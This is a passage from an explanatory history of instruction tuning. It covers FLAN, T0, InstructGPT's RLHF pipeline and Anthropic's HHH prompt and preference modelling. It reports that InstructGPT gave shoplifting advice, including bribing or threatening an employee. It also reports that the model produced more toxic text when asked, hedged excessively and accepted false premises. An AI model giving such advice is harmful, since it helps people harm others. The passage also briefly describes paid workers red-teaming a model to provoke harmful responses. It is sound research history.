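| ANLI, round 3 (harder inference) | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| OpenBookQA (questions about a given fact) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

Comparing FLAN with its untuned base model shows the effect of tuning more directly than comparing it with GPT-3, which had different pretraining. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN's French to English score was about five times the base model's, probably because the base model could already translate but often did something else. Given a few examples, the base model scored 34.7, about as well as FLAN did with none.

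Winogrande is one of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks on which tuning did little. FLAN beat its base model on only three of them. Many of these tasks amount to finishing a text. One item, from a similar dataset, begins "Jane knocked on Susan's door, but there was no answer", and the model must choose between "Jane was out" and "Susan was out". A base model can answer by judging which ending is more probable, which pretraining already taught it to do, and Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions add almost nothing in such cases. FLAN also failed at some very easy requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

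Wei and colleagues then varied the training to see which parts mattered. They held out three types of task and trained on between one and seven of the others. Average scores on the held-out types rose with every type they added except sentiment analysis, and were still rising at seven. With the number of types fixed, using up to four datasets of each type instead of one raised scores by almost 10 per cent. Using more templates for each dataset made hardly any difference, which surprised the team because they had written ten to stop the model from overfitting to one wording.

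The FLAN team tested whether training on many tasks would work as well without instructions. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, so that the French for "The dog runs" simply followed the English. For another, they put the name of the task and dataset before each input. They then tested all versions on four types of task held out of training. FLAN, which was trained with instructions, averaged 55.2. The version trained on bare inputs averaged 37.3, and the version trained on names averaged 46.6, or 47.0 if the test prompts also used names instead of instructions. Names did beat instructions on inference, but largely because of one dataset with only 56 test examples. Apart from that, the experiment is good evidence that the wording of the training tasks matters as well as their number.

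### T0 and its many prompt writers

T0 was about a twelfth of FLAN's size. It started from T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that Google had released publicly. T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which writes the answer. FLAN's base model and GPT-3 have only a decoder, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Google had also pretrained T5 differently, by removing short stretches of text and training the model to restore them, a method called masked language modeling. The version used for T0 then had a shorter period of ordinary next-token training.

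Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries answered BigScience's call for templates. They wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, though the main model trained on only 39 datasets. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the prompt. The organisers also encouraged variety. In one template, the writer claims to be an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora and asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge.

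T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although the largest GPT-3 had 16 times as many parameters. It also beat the untuned T5 on all 11. On RTE, for instance, the median score over the ten prompts rose from 51.8 per cent, close to chance, to 81.2 per cent.

Webson and colleagues reported medians because picking the best prompt with labelled examples gives the model help that a true zero-shot test rules out. GPT-3's published scores came from one prompt per dataset, probably the best one found after some tuning. When the team ran GPT-3 on the ten RTE prompts through OpenAI's paid service, the prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8 per cent, below the 63.5 reported in that paper, and the other nine had a median of 53.0. T0's lead on RTE was therefore larger for an ordinary user than in the published scores.

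GPT-3 kept its lead on Winogrande and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Google had suggested that instructions are redundant for such tasks, so BigScience removed them and tested again. T0's score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7 to 57.9 per cent, about the same as FLAN's. The change made no real difference on Winogrande, so redundant instructions can't be the whole explanation.

BigScience also varied the number of prompts per dataset and, unlike Google, found that more prompts helped. Training with one prompt per dataset raised the RTE median from 51.8 to 79.2. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 improved the median on 8 of the 11 test datasets and made T0 less sensitive to wording on 7. Adding the templates that reverse a task, for an average of about 8 prompts, improved the median on 9. On CB, another inference dataset, the median rose at every step, from 33.9 to 50.9, 64.3 and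 78.6, but the RTE median dropped to 74.9 with an average of 5.7 prompts before recovering to 81.2 with about 8.

### Does instruction tuning need a large model?

The two papers' findings differ most on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned base models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the two largest models' scores on held-out tasks and lowered the scores of the other three. They suggested that learning roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left over to learn how to follow instructions. If this pattern held generally, instruction tuning would have been useful only to the few organisations that had very large models.

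T0 had only 11 billion parameters, and Webson and colleagues reported that tuning also helped at 3 billion. The smaller model scored 85.1 per cent on a test of choosing a story's ending, 74.9 on a test of cause and effect and 64.1 on RTE, all well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But it scored at or barely above chance on Winogrande, the word-sense test and all three rounds of ANLI. The paper's full results compare it with an untuned T5 of 11 billion parameters, not 3 billion. The gains are probably real, since even that larger model was near chance on almost everything, but they cover only some of the tasks.

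The untuned models may also explain part of the disagreement, because a model that already scores near chance can hardly get worse. Google gave its untuned models GPT-3-style prompts, which suit a base model, so their scores may have had more room to fall.

Webson and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was T5's design and masked pretraining, which other researchers had repeatedly found to be a better basis for fine-tuning. The second was that BigScience's prompts varied more in length and style. Later experiments support the first explanation more than the second.

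Another BigScience group, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), tested T5's design most directly in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They pretrained models with six combinations of design and training method on the same 168 billion tokens, using roughly equal computing, and then tuned them all on T0's data. Before tuning, a GPT-style decoder was best, averaging 44.2 per cent on a set of zero-shot tests, compared with 39.9 for an encoder-decoder trained to continue text. After tuning, the best model was an encoder-decoder with masked pretraining, as in T0. Masked pretraining was not enough by itself, because a GPT-style decoder pretrained that way was among the worst. This ranking fits BigScience's first explanation, but it doesn't show that tuning harms small decoders, because a model can rank low after tuning and still be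 better than it was before.

A Google team that included members of both original projects later compared the two sets of prompts. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter T5 on FLAN's data and another on an enlarged version of T0's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores about 25, the zero-shot scores were 41.4 with FLAN's data and 46.1 with T0's. On a set of 23 harder tasks, FLAN's data did slightly better, 28.1 to 26.0. Evidently, if the model was a T5, Google's less varied prompts could teach it something general even at 3 billion parameters.

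The idea that 40 tasks fill a small model's capacity also looks doubtful. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on up to 1,836 tasks, and only the smallest scored best on MMLU with fewer than the full set. They did see some competition between tasks, as scores on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models.

For decoders, the later evidence is more limited. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, tuned Meta's GPT-style models on about 1,500 tasks and reported gains at 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, but this did not test Google's result for models of 8 billion parameters and below. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving as the number of training instructions grew from 10,000 to 50,000, though it was tested on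 a chat benchmark and not on held-out types of task. Google's finding may well be right for the models it tuned in 2021, but 8 billion parameters was not a general threshold.

That made the method available to many more groups. One training run of T0 took 27 hours on 512 cores of Google's AI chips. Webson and colleagues expected that dozens of organisations could repeat their work, and that money would be the main obstacle.

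### How many other groups were close?

Researchers had been putting many tasks into one format since before GPT-3. In 2018, McCann and others built decaNLP, which recast ten tasks as questions about a text, and trained one model on all of them. They did not use a large pretrained language model, and Wei and colleagues note that the model was tested without examples only on new kinds of text, not on new tasks. UnifiedQA, from May 2020, put 20 question-answering datasets into one format and did well on question-answering datasets it had not trained on. Later that year, Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2 simple instructions without tuning it, and it did badly on all of them.

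In 2021 the projects came much closer together. The table shows those that trained models on many tasks and then tested them on new ones, along with ExT5, which used many tasks mainly to improve later fine-tuning on a single task.

| Published | Project | Largest model | Tasks or datasets | What tells the model its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Zhong and others | T5, 770M | 43 | A yes/no question |
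| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | BART, 140M | 61 | Directions written for paid workers, plus examples |
| April 2021 | CrossFit | BART, 140M | 159 | Examples, without instructions |
| September 2021 | FLAN | LaMDA-PT, 137B | 62 | A short instruction |
| October 2021 | T0 | T5, 11B | 62, of which 39 for training | A short instruction in varied wording |
| October 2021 | MetaICL | GPT-2, 770M | 142 | Examples, without instructions |
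| November 2021 | ExT5 | T5, 11B | 107 | Keywords |

Iyer and colleagues showed how different collections present the same item from a cause-and-effect test. The premise is that a terrorist set off a bomb, and the options are that the bomb exploded or that someone deactivated it. FLAN's version includes the question "What is the effect?" and lists the options. BigScience presents the item as an exercise in choosing the more plausible alternative. CrossFit gives only the premise and two lettered options, so the model has to infer the task. Iyer and colleagues had to write instructions for the CrossFit and ExT5 tasks before they could use them.

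Zhong's group and the Natural Instructions team came closest to FLAN. Zhong's group tested its model on new tasks without examples, but every task had to be phrased as a yes/no question. Natural Instructions covered a wider range of tasks and had fuller instructions than FLAN, but its model was about a thousand times smaller and its prompts included examples. FLAN and T0 mainly added scale, along with short instructions for almost any task and prompts without examples.

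If neither FLAN nor T0 had appeared, another group would probably have taken this step soon, more likely after a delay of about six months to a year than of several years. Super-Natural Instructions, the successor to Natural Instructions, appeared in April 2022 with 1,613 tasks and a tuned T5 of 11 billion parameters. Its makers could have read the FLAN and T0 papers by then, so it is only weak evidence of what they would have done without those papers. But they had published the smaller Natural Instructions before either paper existed.

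None of these projects needed human preference data. Many of the labels in their datasets came from people, who had given correct answers to fixed questions rather than choosing between a model's responses. These labels were free to reuse, whereas far less human feedback data was public, as Longpre and colleagues point out. Reusing the labels limited what the models learned to write, because many were a single word or one option from a list. OpenAI later used the kinds of requests its customers made to compare InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's and T0's data.

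## How was InstructGPT trained, and what did human feedback add?

FLAN and T0 learned from answers in existing academic datasets. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write new answers and to rank answers its models had generated. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI released an early version, trained only on the human-written answers, to those customers about eight months before Google published FLAN.

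### An instruction-following model before FLAN

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets programmers send text to the model and receive its output. Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, later described the project's origin in a talk for Scale AI, which supplied some of the project's contractors. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) reports that Ouyang's team was already studying human feedback when, shortly before the API's launch, a colleague suggested developing an easier way to use the models. Ouyang said that making GPT-3 reliable enough for a commercial application took a surprising amount of work and was sometimes impossible.

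OpenAI needed instructions to train on, but customers seldom sent any to GPT-3, presumably because it didn't follow them. They more often typed the start of a text for it to continue, such as a list of baby names with the third left blank. Contractors therefore wrote the first requests. Some were for any task the contractor could think of, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others matched uses that people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' answers and offered the result to customers as a beta. Those who tried it began to send instructions, which OpenAI collected for later models.

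OpenAI dated this first release to January 2021 in a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement, and Ouyang and colleagues give "early 2021", but both statements were made a year later. In a November notice about the API, OpenAI (2021) listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements. This confirms that the models existed before the announcement, but not that they existed before FLAN. The January date is still hard to doubt. OpenAI told developers about the beta in a shared chat channel, and users saw an alert whenever they switched to one of the models, so many outsiders could have contradicted a false date.

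OpenAI therefore didn't need FLAN or T0 to start fine-tuning on instructions. It published its paper on the method a year after the release, so in the meantime other laboratories could more easily see what such a model did than work out how to make one.

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made newer InstructGPT models the default on its API. It had trained them on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a "slightly different" method. The paper's results therefore come from research models that differed somewhat from the ones customers used. OpenAI later used PPO to train text-davinci-003, but not text-davinci-002.

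### Three sets of requests

The research models went through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, each with its own set of requests:

| Stage | Requests by contractors | Requests by customers | Total | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | One written answer each |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
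| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers typed their requests into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI notified them that it might use the text for training. OpenAI took at most about 200 requests from any one customer and removed personal information from the training set. It used some customers' requests only for testing.

About 40 contractors wrote and ranked the answers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues say that the models learned the preferences of these contractors, and of the researchers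 who wrote their instructions, rather than those of humanity in general.

The 11,295 contractor requests were less varied than their number suggests. When a contractor wrote one instruction with several examples, OpenAI made several training requests from it, each with a different example left for the model to answer. The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for answers to customers' requests.

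OpenAI trained the model on this data 16 times over. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting the exact wording of answers it had not seen, which is normally a sign to stop. But the answers it wrote kept improving, as measured by both reward model scores and human ratings. A good answer can be worded in many ways, so predicting one contractor's wording is a poor test of whether a model gives good answers.

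### How one ranking becomes 36 comparisons

In the earlier summarization work, people compared two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The 33,207 requests therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, excluding ties.

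These pairs overlap, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If a contractor ranks answer A above B, C and D, A appears in three of the six pairs and wins all three. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all requests together, A contributed to three separate updates of the reward model's parameters. With nine answers, each contributed to eight. A single pass through the data made the model overfit, meaning that it fitted the particular answers in the training data and became worse at judging new ones.

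OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from one request together. The reward model scores each answer once, the loss combines the scores in every pair, and the parameters change once for the whole group. The loss for a request is the average of the usual pairwise loss:

loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × sum over all pairs of log σ(r_w − r_l)

The reward model's loss is an average over all pairs of answers to a request, so a request with nine answers counts no more than one with four. Training also takes less compute, because the model scores each of nine answers once and reuses those scores for all 36 pairs. With this method, the reward model overfitted less and was much better at predicting human choices it had not seen in training.

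The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which could predict choices slightly better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed far more compute. The smaller reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose data it had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6 per cent of the time. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would.

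In the PPO stage, the model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight for each request, and the reward model scored them. OpenAI repeated the cycle to some extent, collecting rankings of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on them, but most of the ranked answers came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

### The alignment tax

PPO made the model better at handling customers' requests but worse at some academic tests. OpenAI uses the term "alignment tax" for the loss of other abilities that comes from making a model do what people want. If the loss is large, developers may prefer a model that is more capable but less well behaved.

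To reduce it, OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the PPO stage, a variant it calls PPO-ptx. As before, π stands for the model in training and ρ for its starting version, and z is a piece of the original text. Training then maximises:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty. The second part is ordinary pretraining, and γ sets its weight. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. It used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues use "InstructGPT" to mean a model trained this way unless they say otherwise.

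The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Translation scores are in BLEU, HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers, and the other two scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, often with numbers) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
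| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

When prompts included examples, adding pretraining text to PPO training (PPO-ptx) recovered most of the lost benchmark performance. It recovered less when prompts had no examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The model trained only on written answers scored 15.8, so most of the drop on DROP had already occurred during imitation training.

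OpenAI also tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version, could restore the lost scores more simply. It tried this on its 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference and β as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value. The scores never fully recovered, and the answers earned much lower rewards. This is probably because the penalty only measures changes in how the model answers customers' requests. It doesn't directly affect how the model handles other kinds of text, which the pretraining term covers.

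### What each step added

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. (The article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) mistakenly describes it as a single model of about 1.5 billion.) Contractors preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. They preferred the largest version's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time.

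A good prompt accounts for part of that difference. The largest InstructGPT won 71 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given the best prompt the team had found, which included worked examples. GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' answers did better than GPT-3 with the prompt, but InstructGPT still won 73 per cent of comparisons with it. Adding the original training text made little difference to these preferences, so the improvement over the fine-tuned model came from PPO and the reward model.

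These percentages show the order of the models much more reliably than how far apart they are, so they can't be added up to give each step an exact share of the improvement. For example, InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73 per cent of the time, and the supervised model beat a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data 70 per cent of the time. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version in 87 per cent of comparisons, but when the two were compared directly, it won 78 per cent of the time.

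Some of InstructGPT's advantage over the supervised model may also have come from training on many more requests like those in the test, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The supervised model was trained on only 1,430 customer requests, while the reward model was trained on 26,584 and PPO used another 31,144. A fairer comparison would have used a supervised model trained on contractors' written answers to the same customer requests, or on the answers they ranked highest. Ouyang and colleagues mention imitating part of the comparison data as something to explore, but they did not test it.

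The team did check two other sources of bias. The test requests came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, whose style of request puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test with requests that customers had written for GPT-3. They also asked contractors who had produced no training data to judge the answers. InstructGPT kept a clear lead both times.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only the text supplied. It did so 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The evidence on general truthfulness is less clear. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 25 per cent of GPT-3's answers and 69 per cent of InstructGPT's as both true and informative. Two of the test's creators pointed out that the scorer exaggerated the gains.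 Human raters also found an improvement, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in one place as about a doubling and in another as "small but significant".

Like the contractors, OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT on average, according to *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), but some found its answers much less creative than those of the untuned models. OpenAI had not noticed this problem in its tests on public benchmarks.

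### Harmful requests, bias and hedging

While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The paper includes a request for advice on how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave the advice, including a suggestion to bribe or threaten an employee.

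The toxicity tests show the same problem. The models completed sentences, many chosen because they tend to lead to offensive text, and an automatic service scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1. With no instruction, the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models both averaged 0.23. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion, InstructGPT's average fell to 0.20 and GPT-3's stayed at 0.23. When it asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", GPT-3's average rose to 0.29 and InstructGPT's to 0.40. Training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Jan Leike, who co-led the project, told Kahn that this made abuse easier.

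Human feedback did not measurably reduce bias. One test compares sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" with the same sentence using "she". It measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two, where 1 means an even split and 0 means complete certainty about one. Lower scores count as more bias. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored 0.74. When instructed to be respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.80 and InstructGPT scored 0.70. Ouyang and colleagues caution that InstructGPT may have become more certain of its choices in general, whether or not they match a stereotype.

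Some faults probably came from the feedback. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that no one could accurately predict the result and listed several factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. OpenAI had instructed contractors to reward humility about what is known, so the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises, and gave several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because too few training requests contained false premises.

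### A comparison with FLAN and T0

To test whether free academic data would have worked as well as the new human data, OpenAI fine-tuned two more copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN's data and one on data from T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. FLAN's collection had 1.2 million examples, and OpenAI sampled about as many from T0's 96 million. The team saved each model at several points in training and used the version that its own reward model scored highest. This gave both copies a fair chance, because those versions were the most likely to please OpenAI's contractors. The reward for the FLAN copy had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have helped.

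Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN data 78 per cent of the time, and to a copy fine-tuned on T0 data 79 per cent of the time. Both copies did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. They also lost to the supervised model, winning 30 per cent (FLAN) and 27 per cent (T0) of those comparisons. The comparison with the supervised model is more informative about the data, because none of those three models was trained with reinforcement learning. It suggests that about 13,000 requests with purpose-written answers were more useful to OpenAI's customers than a million academic examples.

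Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why InstructGPT did better than models fine-tuned on academic datasets. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. These datasets also rarely contain the variety of inputs that real users send.

OpenAI ran the comparison on requests from its own customers and had its own contractors judge the answers, so it shows which data suited OpenAI's product, not which made the better model in general. FLAN and T0 do better on academic tests. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the largest InstructGPT scored 66.8 per cent without examples, up from 56.3 for GPT-3. FLAN scored 78.3 and T0 81.2 in their own papers, although neither was trained on that type of task. Differences in prompts and base models make the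 comparison rough, but T0 reached its score with a sixteenth of InstructGPT's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

### What the training cost and who could have paid for it

Pretraining GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (0.13 per cent as much) and PPO-ptx used 60 (1.6 per cent). The human work took about 20,000 hours, according to OpenAI. Shared equally among 40 contractors, that would be 500 hours each, or roughly three months of full-time work. At an assumed 25 dollars an hour, it would cost half a million dollars.

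Any organisation that could pretrain a very large model could therefore afford both the human work and the computing. Google had such a model by September 2021, and DeepMind and Anthropic soon published work on theirs. The result for the smallest InstructGPT suggests that a very large base model was not essential. T5, which anyone could download, had more than eight times as many parameters as that InstructGPT. But the contractors only judged the small model better than GPT-3 at following requests, which does not show that it was good enough to sell. OpenAI had also used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train it.

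Customers' requests were harder to obtain. By March 2021, nine months after the API's launch, tens of thousands of developers were building on it and more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Relatively little of this activity went into InstructGPT, because OpenAI used only requests typed into the Playground, not the traffic from finished applications. The PPO set averaged six requests per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. The variety of these requests probably mattered more than their number. In the talk that Andresen summarised, Ouyang said he suspected this variety was why InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its training had barely covered either.

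A laboratory without customers could still have copied the first step, because OpenAI's original instruction-following model had needed only GPT-3 and contractors who wrote both the requests and the answers. Such a laboratory could also have paid people to rank answers to invented requests, but it would have had to guess what real users wanted.

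## How did Anthropic build its assistant?

Anthropic, which had no customers whose requests it could collect, published two papers on assistants. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues described an assistant that was a base model with a long prompt. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues described one trained with RLHF on paid workers' conversations.

Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant mainly as a testbed for alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. They thought most earlier alignment research had been either theoretical or limited to narrow systems, because researchers had no capable general-purpose system to study before large language models. People can ask a general assistant anything, so its failures are easier to find, and researchers can try several methods on it to see which is simplest and works best. The team agreed with critics that far more capable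 systems might need different methods, but thought a well-behaved assistant at 2021's level was the best starting point. They also thought that if researchers kept failing to build one, that would be a good argument for more caution in building and deploying larger models.

They called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH for short:

- A helpful assistant attempts the task efficiently, asks for missing information and suggests a better approach if the request is ill-informed.
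- An honest assistant gives accurate information, including about its own abilities. It is also calibrated, so if it claims 80 per cent confidence, it is right about 80 per cent of the time.
- A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that these criteria are partly subjective and can conflict, and said that whoever deploys an AI is responsible for how they define the criteria. Anthropic has since published a much longer definition, a constitution for its model Claude that runs to more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026).

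### What the prompt contained

The full prompt is in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub. It begins with a short description of a polite and honest assistant that doesn't let caution "get too much in the way of being useful". The 14 invented conversations follow. In the first, someone asks whether salt matters when making spaghetti, and the assistant checks that they mean salt in the cooking water. In another, someone asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant recommends looking it up, and gives its uncertain recollection only after the person says they have no internet access. In a third, someone asks for a poem that is sceptical about marriage, and the assistant supplies one by Yeats, then admits that it may have misremembered the text.

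Players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's models, had already been using much shorter prompts to create similar helpful AI characters since about 2020. Anthropic later described modern assistants in a similar way. Under what it calls the persona selection model, the language model simulates a character whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves.

### Training a model to act as if prompted

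A prompt of 4,600 words takes up much of the text a model can handle at once, and the model has to process it in every conversation. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect from putting them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in the prompt, the model predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it does not learn to start a new text with 64.

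They therefore used a method they called context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as the model with it. Write C for the prompt, X for some other text, p₀ for the base model's probabilities and p_θ for those of the model in training. The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

loss = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Suppose the prompted model gives "Sure" an 80 per cent probability of being the next word and everything else 20 per cent, while the unprompted model gives each 50 per cent. The loss for that word is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the unprompted model gives the same probabilities as the prompted one. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same measure, but here the loss pulls the model towards its prompted version.

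In the version Bai and colleagues used in 2022, half the text came from the pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each Stack Exchange question was presented as a user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. They ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over this text and stored its probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position, plus the combined probability of all other tokens. They then trained models of every size to match the stored probabilities, using 350 million tokens. The largest distilled model performed about as well as the same base model with the prompt, and no one had to write more example answers.

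The prompt and the distillation did little harm to large models' performance. Scores dropped slightly at every size on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. On programming tests, small models got clearly worse and the largest improved a little. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, larger base models did worse than smaller ones, but after distillation larger models did better.

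Readers disagreed about what this meant for AI safety. In a forum discussion, *[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, one reader was encouraged that larger models responded better to the prompt. He took this as evidence that more capable models represent human values better internally, and that a little training can connect this representation to their output. Another replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for thinking alignment is extremely hard, would have predicted the same results. The objection is fair, because pessimists doubt that a capable system will act on human values more than they doubt that it can represent them. The first reader agreed that the results would not change a pessimist's mind and called them somewhat weak evidence.

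### Do rankings teach more than good examples?

Askell and colleagues also compared imitation with preference modelling, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained imitation models on the good responses in a dataset, and preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) on pairs of better and worse responses. They then tested whether each kind of model could identify the better of two new responses. An imitation model's choice was the response to which it gave the higher average probability per token.

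Preference models did much better than imitation models on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as ranking summaries, and their lead often grew with size. They did hardly any better on tasks with only two possible verdicts, such as whether Python code passes its tests. This makes sense because an imitation model is trained only on examples from the good end of the scale, so it learns little about what makes a decent summary worse than an excellent one. It misses much less when all working code counts as equally good.

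Helpfulness is a matter of degree, so the result favoured preference training for assistants. But these experiments only measured how well models recognise good responses, and the paper included no reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues expected a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve roughly in step with its preference model. The second paper could test that prediction.

### Learning first from public votes

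Human comparisons are expensive, and Askell and colleagues wanted to need fewer of them. They added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. It used judgements that people had already made on public websites. For Stack Exchange, they scored each answer by this formula, rounded to the nearest whole number:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

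An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, because log₂(7 + 1) is 3 and acceptance adds 1. An unaccepted answer with one upvote scores 1. Two answers to the same question with different scores make one comparison. Reddit votes and Wikipedia edits that other editors had undone provided more comparisons.

Preference models that had gone through this stage learned new tasks from less data. The gains were largest with only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, and appeared even on tasks that had little to do with the websites. The researchers were surprised that the stage usually helped more when they turned the comparisons into separate good and bad labels than when they kept them as rankings.

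Bai and colleagues used the same stage for every preference model in their 2022 paper. Any laboratory could have downloaded the same websites, so part of what OpenAI had bought from contractors was available for free. Anthropic still hired workers to find out what people want from an assistant, which it could not learn from the websites.

### Conversations with paid workers

Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and others from the freelancing site Upwork. They chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. Their instructions, which jareddk posted with the prompt, were to treat the AI "like a friend or an expert" and ask for help with any task that involves text. The examples included explaining a legal contract and comforting a parent whose daughter had left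 for college, but Anthropic asked workers to make up their own tasks.

Workers did this in two separate projects. In the helpfulness project, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness project, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (known as red teaming) and chose the more harmful response. The table shows how many comparisons each project produced and which models wrote the responses.

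| Source of the responses | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several responses (usually 16) according to a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

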